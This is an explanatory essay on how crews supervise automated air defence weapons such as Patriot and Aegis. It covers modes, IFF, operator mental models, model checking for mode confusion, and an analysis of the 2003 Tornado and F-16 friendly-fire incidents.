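# Operator Understanding and System Predictability in the Oversight of Automated Weapons

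## How people supervise air defence weapons that can fire automatically

Air defence systems use radar to find aircraft and missiles, identify each one's type and owner, and guide interceptor missiles to the hostile ones. In the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, computers can do all of this, including firing, while people watch and intervene when something looks wrong. These supervisors have sometimes allowed a mistaken attack or ordered one themselves. Patriot units shot down a British and an American jet in 2003, and the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988.

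A supervisor may fail to stop such an attack because the radar or its software behaved in a way that nobody at the console could have foreseen, or because the crew misunderstood what a correctly working system was doing. Both can happen in a single incident. The remedy depends on the cause, since more reliable equipment does little to help operators who misunderstand equipment that already works as designed.

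The problem of supervising weapons that can fire automatically is older than the current debate about AI weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, describes Patriot and Aegis as weapons that have been fielded for decades and can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

### The two systems and their crews

Patriot is a land-based system that the Army first fielded in January 1984. Its basic firing unit, the battery, has one radar, a set of launchers and an engagement control station. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes the station's crew of three: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications operator. Only the officer and the assistant work directly with the automated system. Several batteries report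 to a battalion centre called the information and coordination central. A tactical director and an assistant there coordinate the control stations, but they have limited ability to affect a battery's equipment remotely. Above the battalion, an Air Force controlling authority gives permission to engage.

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Its operators sit in the combat information centre, a room of consoles inside the ship. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) simulates the eleven-person team of a cruiser that runs air defence for a battle group. A force tactical action officer makes the major decisions about what a contact is and whether to release weapons. A coordinator under this officer directs friendly aircraft and the other ships' weapons, and two more officers do the equivalent jobs for the cruiser alone. Five people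 gather evidence: one runs the radar, one listens for electronic emissions, one handles data links with other units, one keeps track of friendly aircraft, and an identification supervisor challenges unknown ones. A missile systems supervisor fires on orders, and another person keeps the equipment running. A decision to fire therefore depends on reports that have passed through several people, whereas in a Patriot battery two people at consoles see most of the available information.

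### From detection to intercept

When a Patriot battery's radar detects an object, the computer begins to follow it as a track and classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, a cruise missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar emissions). In a separate identification step, the operator or the computer labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), this label is based on the track's location and speed, its electronic emissions and its response to IFF (identification friend or foe). An error in classification or identification can make a friendly aircraft look like a legitimate target.

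*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the operators then add information and context that the radar cannot supply, decide whether the track is hostile and a valid target, and apply the rules of engagement. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Higher commanders must write new rules for each theatre and bring them into force quickly, partly to prevent friendly-fire shootdowns. The U.S. Army's 1997 field manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, lists among these rules the weapon control status, which governs how freely units may fire, and the criteria for firing in self-defence. Air Force controllers can also direct a battery's fire by voice or data link.

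A launcher can fire only when it is set to "ready" rather than "standby". After launch, the missile manoeuvres towards the target. The newest type, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys the target by hitting it. Until then, the operators can still abort the missile.

Aegis crews go through much the same stages, which Calfee and Rowe group into detection and reporting, classification, and response. The response may be a radio query, a warning, a fighter sent to inspect the contact, or a missile. Their simulation gives some idea of how much judgement classification requires. It adds up weighted scores for a contact's course, speed, altitude, emissions, point of origin and IFF reply, and compares the total with thresholds drawn from air defence experts and naval practice. The thresholds change with the general threat level, so a contact that scores 460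 counts as neutral at the lowest level, suspect at the middle one and hostile at the highest. A crew's expectations thus affect what it concludes from the same radar picture, even before any automation is involved.

### Identification friend or foe

In IFF, equipment at the battery or on the ship transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. There are five kinds of exchange, called modes, which are unrelated to the weapon's own modes. Modes 1 and 2 carry military codes. Both military and civil aircraft use Mode 3, which air traffic controllers rely on. Mode C reports altitude. Mode 4 is encrypted, so a valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

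A missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile than a correct reply is that it is friendly. The transponder may have failed, the pilot may have switched it off, the codes may be wrong, or the interrogating equipment may be faulty. Airliners cannot send Mode 4 replies. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises crews to get other aircraft to the contact. If time is short and no correct reply comes, however, the manual says "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

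### The modes of Patriot and Aegis

A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input. Patriot has two independent settings. According to the U.S. Army's 1987 manual on Patriot operations and training, engagement can be automatic or semi-automatic, and identification can be automatic or manual. Aegis crews achieve similar effects with "doctrines", sets of conditions that people define in advance and then activate. Kahn and colleagues match the two systems as follows.

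| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies the track | Automatic identification mode | IFF doctrine questions aircraft in a chosen area; identification doctrine assigns an identity; drop-track doctrine removes false contacts from the display |
| The computer picks out threats, a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine (SM stands for Standard Missile) |
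| The computer fires, a person can halt it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

In semi-automatic engagement, the system fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic engagement it fires unless a person stops it. Hesitation, distraction or a lost radio message therefore allows a shot in automatic mode that it would have prevented in semi-automatic mode. An operator who is wrong about the current mode, known as mode confusion, can wait for more information in the belief that waiting is safe.

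Patriot's identification and engagement settings are independent, so a battery can also combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. A person then authorises every shot, but relies on the computer's classification of the target as hostile. The human decision adds very little unless the operator checks that classification against another source.

Operators must do more than read a switch to know which mode the system is in. Patriot shows operators different information in different modes, and soldiers interviewed by Drzymala and colleagues described crews who changed a setting and then failed to return to the correct mode. An operator who ignores the mode may also lose track of how the defence plan, radar settings and engagement mode affect one another.

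### Why ballistic missiles leave little time

Hawley recounts that the engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode derived from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s built to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in cluttered airspace where classification and identification errors are more likely. Early studies in which Hawley took part found the logic too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft, because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised leaving the automatic mode off.

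Starting in 1988, the U.S. Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, a task for which semi-automatic operation was too slow. According to Hawley, these engagements are too complex and too brief for people to take a direct part. Requesting permission from the Air Force can alone take longer than the time available, and the problem is worse when several missiles arrive together. By 1997, the Army's manual instructed battalions to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, explaining that operators have very little time to make decisions once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile.

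The Aegis naval air defence system has an automatic mode called Auto-Special. Calfee and Rowe describe it as intended for fast anti-ship missiles that appear very close to the ship, where it reduces both reaction time and human error.

The case for automatic fire against real missiles is strong, but it depends on the computer classifying targets correctly. If the computer labels an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the crew has to discover the mistake in the few moments it would have to respond to a missile.

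### Supervisory control and the operator's mental model

Human factors researchers call a person's role in automatic operation supervisory control, or on-the-loop control. The machine acts, and the person sets goals, watches and intervenes when needed. In-the-loop control leaves all or most decisions to people, and Hawley puts Patriot's semi-automatic mode in this category. The engineer Thomas Sheridan originated the idea of supervisory control while thinking about spacecraft so distant that signals from the ground arrived too late to steer them. He later ranked automation on a ten-level scale, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco apply to air defence in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion. Semi-automatic engagement closely fits level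 five and automatic engagement level six.

Sheridan lists the supervisor's tasks as planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. On an Aegis ship, much of the human judgement in an Auto-Special engagement comes early, when people decide which contacts will meet the conditions for firing and when to activate the doctrine. After that, they can still halt the engagement. Paul Scharre, who helped to write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, insists that this power matters a great deal. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he compares a crewed ship in Auto-Special with the same ship turned towards enemy territory after everyone has got off, and says the risks are vastly different.

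The effectiveness of a veto in practice depends on the operator who holds it. Patriot operators have few opportunities to influence an automatic engagement, and Hawley calls this "mostly an all-or-none operating mode." Their attention also limits how well they can supervise the system. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Patriot operators in a theatre of war typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time.

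Supervisors also see the outside world, and the weapon's response to it, through a computer. To judge whether a display makes sense, they need a mental model, which is a set of beliefs about what the system does, under what conditions, and why. Hawley and colleagues, following the engineer Jens Rasmussen, describe it as a person's perception of the environment together with an idea of how the system turns inputs into outputs. An accurate model lets an operator predict what will happen when a launcher is moved to ready or the mode changes. Operators who follow every procedure correctly can still be surprised by the system if their model is inaccurate.

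Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with a median score of eight out of eight. Poor awareness of the system's mode ranked fifth. The respondents know the consoles, but the group was small, and their opinions about what might go wrong do not measure how often it does.

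Automation bias, which came seventh, is unwarranted reliance on a system's output. A person may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or may act because it gave wrong advice. Most of the soldiers thought their training had warned them thoroughly enough against simply accepting a recommendation to fire, but the most experienced technicians were more worried about automation bias. The interviews also led Drzymala and colleagues to question the usual view of automation bias as uncritical trust, because an operator who does not know how a fault or a change in the surroundings affects the radar may have no reason to doubt a wrong label and so accept it.

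## How to tell an unpredictable system from an operator's mistaken model of it

A weapon can surprise its crew because nobody could have foreseen what it did, or because the crew did not know something that other people knew. In ordinary speech "unpredictable" covers both cases, so the word needs a narrower meaning before it can help explain an accident.

### Predictability and understandability

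In September 2020 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel's study of military AI. Predictability and understandability were already central to international talks on autonomous weapons, but UNIDIR's press release for the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), describes "significant ambiguity" about what either word means.

Holland Michel distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is the degree to which a system performs a task as well as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. Operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate the system's individual actions. Understandability, a separate quality, is the degree to which a given person can grasp why the system behaves as it does.

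The study's example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. The drone may be technically predictable, in that it flies as reliably as it did in every test, while its operators cannot predict which turns it will take because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Conversely, if a weapon always fires at the only vehicle in view, everyone can anticipate what it will do, but its accuracy in snow may be unknown if the manufacturer tested it only in a desert.

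Holland Michel concludes that "all autonomous systems exhibit a degree of inherent operational unpredictability." Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, quotes this and objects that it proves little. According to Wood, a soldier sent into tunnels in place of an autonomous system would be just as hard to anticipate, and so would a computer that always gives the same output for the same input. Wood thinks the useful question is whether people can predict what a system will do in a given situation.

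An engineer can answer that question by feeding situations into a system and recording what comes out. A supervisor at a console is less able to answer it, because the display may omit one of the inputs that determine what the system does next. A system can therefore be predictable in Wood's sense but unpredictable to the person who is supposed to stop it.

Weapons that fire automatically also depend on events that nobody controls. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out that the environment triggers these weapons, so a user who switches one on does not know the specific target, or when and where the weapon will apply force. This applies to a Patriot battery in automatic mode, even though its software follows fixed rules. Commanders can narrow the possible outcomes by restricting the types of target, the area and the period of operation.

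An operator can predict a system without understanding it. Wood argues that soldiers can use a weapon responsibly if they know when it works and when it does not, even if they cannot explain its choice of targets. Wood compares AI systems to animals in combat roles. A dog handler learns to anticipate the dog without fully knowing its reasons. Understanding a system also does not guarantee that an operator can predict it. The rule "fire if the battery is in automatic mode" is easy to understand, but an operator who cannot see the mode cannot use the rule to predict whether the battery will fire.

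Some explanations do not bring understanding. Wood retells a case from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which an image-recognition system produced two maps of a photograph of a dog, each marking the points that counted as evidence for a different label. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same. A user who saw only the husky map might have thought that it explained the system's answer.

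Wood probably underrates the importance of understanding in air defence. Knowing when a weapon works is enough while conditions resemble those in training, but supervisors are there largely for conditions that do not. Spotting a wrong label in those conditions takes some understanding of the radar, as the interviews by Drzymala and colleagues suggested.

Predictability and understandability depend on the person as well as the machine. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, write that neither is static or universally measurable, because both vary with the environment and with people's capacity to understand the system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise defines predictability in terms of outcomes, such as performance and safety, that arise from tasks, systems and users together. A claim that a weapon is predictable is therefore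 incomplete unless it specifies who is predicting and what that person knows. For example, the officer who set a weapon's mode may be certain that it will launch, while a director at battalion who has not been told the mode may only be able to guess.

### Three sources of surprise

Information theory offers a way to separate the machine's contribution to a surprise from the operator's. The calculation below is only an illustration. It applies two textbook identities to an invented battery and includes no measurements.

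The surprise of an event is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the probability that the observer gave it. An event that the observer thought 50% likely carries 1 bit of surprise, one thought 25% likely carries 2 bits, and one thought 5% likely carries 4.3 bits. Let Y be the system's behaviour, S the information on the display, and Z the undisplayed state, meaning the settings and conditions that affect Y but that the operator cannot see. Write p for the true probabilities of Y given S, and q for the operator's. Then, on average over many occasions,

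expected surprise = H(Y|S) + D(p‖q)

The entropy H(Y|S) is the average surprise of an observer who reads the same display and holds exactly the right probabilities. The divergence D(p‖q), averaged over the possible displays, is the extra surprise that comes from holding the wrong ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the operator's probabilities are correct. The entropy splits again:

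H(Y|S) = H(Y|S,Z) + I(Y;Z|S)

H(Y|S,Z) is the uncertainty that would remain if the operator could also see Z, and the mutual information I(Y;Z|S) is the uncertainty that seeing Z would remove. Expected surprise is therefore the sum of three parts: intrinsic unpredictability, H(Y|S,Z); hidden state, I(Y;Z|S); and the operator's mistaken model, D(p‖q).

Suppose a battery with a target in range fires if and only if it is in automatic mode, half of all batteries are in automatic mode, and the display doesn't show the mode. An operator thinks there is a 5% chance that the battery will fire. The operator's surprise is 4.3 bits if it fires and 0.07 bits if it doesn't, and each happens half the time, so the average is about 2.2 bits. None of this surprise is intrinsic, because anyone who knew the mode could predict whether the battery would fire. Hidden state accounts for 1 bit, the uncertainty of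 a fair coin toss. The other 1.2 bits come from the operator's mistaken belief that automatic fire is rare.

If the display now shows that the battery is in automatic mode but the operator's belief stays at 5%, the surprise is 4.3 bits, and all of it comes from the mistaken model. The table adds a few variations.

| Situation | Intrinsic | Hidden state | Mistaken model | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
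| Mode not shown, operator believes 5% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Mode not shown, operator believes 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Display shows automatic, operator believes 5% | 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Display shows semi-automatic, operator believes 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mode shown, operator's belief follows it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mode not shown, one automatic launch in ten fails at random, operator believes 5% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

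Training alone can reduce the operator's average surprise from 2.2 bits to 1 by correcting the belief about how common automatic mode is. Only information about this particular battery can remove the last bit. A new display can provide this information, but it reduces surprise only if operators use it. If half the displays read "automatic" and half "semi-automatic", and operators ignore them all, the average surprise is still 2.2 bits, but all of it now counts as mistaken model. Without the displays, 1 bit of it counted as hidden state. An investigator would then report more operator error for the same events.

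The split also depends on what the analyst counts as knowable. In the last row of the table, one automatic launch in ten fails for no known reason, which accounts for the 0.2 bits of intrinsic unpredictability. If an engineer discovers that launches fail whenever a relay overheats, the relay's temperature becomes part of Z and the 0.2 bits move to hidden state, though the battery behaves as before. If every such cause counts as knowable, a computer that follows fixed rules has almost no intrinsic unpredictability. Even the tunnel drone would be fully predictable to someone with a complete map of the tunnels.

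A workable convention is to put into Z only facts that already existed and that a feasible display, message or phone call could have delivered before the decision. This includes the engagement mode but excludes the flight path an aircraft has yet to take. S poses a similar problem, because a setting may appear on a screen in small type or two menus down. If it counts as displayed, an operator who missed it had a mistaken model. If it does not, the operator faced a hidden state. An investigation ought to state where it drew these lines, because their placement considerably influences who gets the blame.

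The measure has other limits. It gives all surprises equal weight, whether they concern a false alarm or a pilot's death. It is also very sensitive to strong beliefs, so an operator who gives firing no chance has an infinite expected surprise if the battery could fire. And a crew can correctly predict that the battery will fire but be wrong about what it is firing at. To capture that error, Y has to represent something else, such as whether the computer's label is correct.

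### The counterfactual test

Investigators of a real accident rarely know what probabilities the crew had in mind, so they need a question they can answer from the evidence. They can ask whether an operator who knew more, but had the same software, equipment and time, would have prevented the outcome.

The better-informed operator's extra knowledge has to be about the system. An operator who knew that the track was a friendly aircraft would have stopped the attack, so under a test that allowed this knowledge, every mistaken shot would count as ignorance. The better-informed operator may know which mode the battery is in, what the computer bases its labels on and when those labels tend to be wrong, but has to work out the aircraft's identity from the evidence the crew had.

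Considering one change at a time helps to separate the causes. If an operator with correct beliefs and the original display would have acted differently, the mistaken model mattered. If the operator would also have needed to see a setting that the display omitted, hidden state mattered. If even that would not have been enough, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a fault nobody knew about or a deadline too short for anyone to use what they knew. In each case the investigator should be able to name the action that would have made the difference, such as aborting the missile, changing the mode or leaving the launchers on standby.

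Even if a better-informed operator would have prevented an attack, the system may also have been a cause. If a more accurate classifier would have prevented the same attack with the same poorly informed crew, then both the system and the crew's beliefs were causes. Nor was the operator necessarily careless, since the mistaken belief may have come from the training course or the manual. The fair comparison is with an operator whom realistic training could produce. Someone who had memorised the source code could have prevented many accidents, but no army can staff its consoles with such people.

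### Searching for mode confusion before an accident

Engineers can look for one kind of mistaken model, mode confusion, while they are still designing a system. Mode confusion became a serious concern in airliner cockpits in the 1990s, and Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) note in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* that it had played a part in several crashes. They proposed describing both the automation and the pilot's mental model of it as finite state machines, which list the conditions that something can be in and the rules for moving between them. A program runs the two machines together through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they disagree. Computer scientists call this kind of exhaustive search model checking, and had used it mainly on hardware and communication protocols.

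Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analyses a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. The autopilot has a pitch mode, which governs how the aircraft climbs, and a separate setting called altitude capture. When capture is armed, the aircraft will level off at the altitude the pilot selected. Near that altitude, the autopilot simultaneously disarms capture and switches to a pitch mode that levels the aircraft off. If the pilot then selects an ordinary climb mode, the aircraft stops levelling off and, because capture is still disarmed, climbs without limit.

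One captain, cleared to 5,000 feet, selected that altitude and began to climb. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off by itself. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel, which put the autopilot back into a climb mode. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." It levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The captain's diagnosis was also wrong, because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign was a small window on the instrument panel changing from "ALT" to blank.

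To reproduce the problem, Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. The pilot's model has one variable, whether the aircraft is going to level off at the selected altitude. Arming capture turns this variable on, and it stays on until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot disarms capture. This is a sensible simplification, since a pilot should not have to think about how the autopilot levels off. The two models agree as long as the pilot's variable is on exactly when the aircraft is set to level off, either because capture is armed or because levelling off has begun. The checker took a quarter of a second on a late-1990s computer to find a sequence that breaks this condition.

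| Event | Autopilot's pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | What the pilot believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a climb mode | Climb | No | No | Yes |

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this flaw by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand, and had suggested a repair that kept capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby ran the checker on the repaired design, it found a new disagreement, in which a pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button would disarm capture without expecting to. After a further change, it found another, which arose if the pilot pressed the capture button a second time while the aircraft was already levelling off. One more change made the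 two machines agree in all seven states that they could reach. People working by hand had missed some of the problems even with so few states to check.

Rushby also tested a forgetful pilot, by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief at any moment. Disagreements between the pilot's belief and the system's state then appeared everywhere. They stopped mattering when the design included a light that was on whenever capture was armed and the pilot checked it before every action. The two could still differ for a while, but never just after the pilot had acted. This result depends on the pilot checking the light, and experiments on pilots' mode awareness give reason to doubt that people do.

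Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a closely related method that gives more weight to the display. They compare the machine with the model a user could form from the manual and the instruments, and look for cases where two machine states look the same to the user but respond differently to the same action. Even a careful user cannot predict the machine's response in these cases. Rushby notes that they found an example in an autopilot then in service. Their method searches for hidden state, whereas Rushby's first analysis looks for a plausible but mistaken model.

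Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, make a similar distinction for a system that a driver must supervise. They separate ambiguities in the specification, which allow two systems built from the same document to behave differently, from ambiguities in the interface, which keep the driver from learning the system's internal state. They traced 23 ambiguous transitions to three ambiguities in the specification, and found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their interface requirements.

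The same technique would work on a simplified air defence battery. Suppose the computer has already labelled a track as a hostile missile. The battery can be in automatic or semi-automatic mode, and its launchers can be at ready or on standby. Of these four states, it fires by itself only in automatic mode with launchers at ready. An operator who wrongly believes the battery is in semi-automatic mode expects no launch without approval. While the launchers are on standby, that prediction is correct, so the battery's behaviour gives the operator no reason to question the belief. A checker would immediately list the one step that exposes the error, which is moving the launchers to ready. An order to do this preceded the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003.

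Such a search can find flaws, but it cannot show that a design has none. The analyst has to guess what operators believe, usually from training materials, and Rushby does not claim to represent any particular pilot, or even the real autopilot with full accuracy. A designer can still ask how complicated the simplest adequate mental model must be. If it needs many states, Rushby suggests, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably, and it would make little sense to blame an operator for failing to keep that model in mind.

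The search also doesn't show how often a disagreement would occur, or account for crews who know the right model but are too busy to recall it. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the checker with a simulation of pilots and automation over time, which can represent some of what a list of modes leaves out. For air defence, the most serious gap is that the search leaves out the outside world. If a crew knows its battery is in automatic mode and knows exactly what that mode does, its model will match the machine's behaviour in every state, even when both crew and machine misidentify a friendly jet as a missile.

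## The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

For the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the US Army deployed 41 Patriot batteries and its allies another 13, while coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties. According to the US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, the batteries destroyed all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they engaged. Within eleven days they also shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the war, so nearly one in five was a friendly-fire shootdown.

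### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado, serial number ZG710, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent. A Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated in parallel with the US Army. It had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses, which makes this the best documented of the three incidents. Its findings appear in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its system began to track the Tornado and displayed it as an anti-radiation missile flying directly towards them. An IFF interrogation brought no reply. The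 crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The rules of engagement allowed a battery to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the crew fired.

The label was wrong because the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it started down towards the airfield. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to the known threat from Iraq.

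The Tornado failed to answer because its IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. Ground staff had checked the encrypted Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and a British air defence unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no problem, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, and certain power failures in this equipment gave no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, and they were in the right positions. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed transponder, but the crew did not know that they needed to use them.

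At first, soldiers in another Patriot unit heard that the dead airmen were to blame. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Texas television station by a journalist who had been embedded with a Patriot battalion, mentions published accounts that the airmen had not turned the IFF on. The British board considered this possibility and rejected it.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. Poor communications may also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted exchange that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board judged that the missing codes made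 the accident more likely, but if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

American and British officials gave different weight to the transponder's failure. US Central Command, the joint headquarters that ran the war, concluded that the battery had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure. The British board treated the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The others included the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the aircraft's route, which planners had chosen without allowing for the locations of the Patriot batteries. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament,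 said that no single cause was to blame.

The British account is more convincing, because a silent transponder should not be enough for the system to classify a jet as a missile. The misclassification was a clear system error, and tighter criteria would probably have saved the Tornado even with the same Patriot crew. Anyone who knew the criteria, the aircraft's flight path and the state of its transponder could have predicted the error.

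Neither the airmen nor the Patriot crew knew that the transponder had failed. The airmen could have switched to the lost-IFF procedure if a warning light had come on. The Patriot crew were missing radio equipment, so they could not contact others who might have recognised the aircraft. Two of the recommendations that followed the inquiry address undetected IFF failures. One was to complete an IFF check by challenge and response after every take-off, and the other was to modify the Tornado so that its cockpit warning would come on in every type of IFF failure.

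The crew's mental model of the system also contributed. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. A crew that knew how loosely the computer defined an anti-radiation missile would have had reason to doubt the label. It would also have known that the lack of a reply from the aircraft's dead IFF transponder was poor confirmation, because the computer had already used the missing reply in assigning the label.

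The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A better-informed crew might well have used more of the minute it had, though it would have been risking its own lives if the missile was real. The case for a mistaken model is therefore good but less certain than the case for a system error.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis supervised by Nancy Leveson, examines the same accident using Leveson's method for analysing failures of control. The method is based on the view that accidents happen mostly when a controller's model of a process does not match the process, and that they can happen even if no component has failed. McCarthy compares the two crews' actions. The airmen confirmed that their IFF switches were correct and began their descent, and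 the battery's computer then classified their aircraft as a missile. Both crews had indications that agreed with what they already believed, and had no way to learn what the other crew was seeing.

### Whether a person or the computer fired at the Tornado

Accounts of the Tornado's loss disagree about which mode the battery was in. Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that it was in semi-automatic mode, and that an operator accepted the wrong label and authorised the shot. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system had been in "autonomous mode". Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and writes that a change after the Tornado's loss allowed batteries to "remain" in it. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) quotes the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, describing the wartime operating protocol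 as "largely automatic".

FlightGlobal's phrase comes from a confusion of terms. In the British findings, a battery operates autonomously when it is cut off from its battalion headquarters and acts on its own authority. The term describes the battery's place in the chain of command and could apply in either engagement mode.

The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile, had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and could have delayed firing, though it does not name the engagement mode. These statements fit Scharre's version much better than a launch by the computer, and they come from an inquiry with access to witnesses. A person probably decided to fire at the Tornado.

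The other accounts may still be largely correct. Hawley says that the batteries involved in the later F/A-18 shootdown were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that a battery could fire automatically at ballistic missiles while its crew authorised shots at everything else. A force set up this way would be "largely automatic" in a war where ballistic missiles were the main threat. The battery that shot down the Tornado could have been set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles but still have needed a person's approval to fire at an anti-radiation missile.

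If Scharre is right about the mode, the requirement for human approval was in force and did not prevent the shootdown. The crew could have refused, but they had no information that gave them a reason to.

### The F-16

In the second incident, on 24 March, an aircraft attacked a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to Central Command's first account, which Fox News carried in *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot responded with an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

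MIT Technology Review reports that the pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy surface-to-air missile system. The F-16 was looking for Iraqi air defences at the time, according to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), so the pilot had reason to expect that a radar tracking the aircraft would be hostile.

It is less clear how close the battery came to firing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that the battery locked on in preparation for a launch, while Central Command's first account mentions only the lock. The difference matters because Patriot uses a single radar for jobs that older air defence systems divided among several, so a pilot cannot tell just from detecting its beam that the crew intends to shoot. Patriot radars had repeatedly locked on to friendly aircraft. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile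 Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the defence analyst Benjamin Lambeth on pilots who had to release chaff, manoeuvre hard and call the airborne radar controllers to get a Patriot to break its lock.

StrategyPage adds that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to correct the system while it was tracking a friendly jet. The Army's statement on the three incidents does not mention this, and one website is not enough evidence to base an argument on.

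It therefore remains uncertain whether the Patriot system made an error. Tracking an aircraft is part of its normal work, and no published finding shows that it had labelled the F-16 as hostile. The pilot could not tell whose radar it was and made a reasonable but wrong assumption, which a radio call could have corrected. The incident shows that people outside a weapon's crew also act on beliefs about it, and that they may have only seconds and a warning signal to go on.

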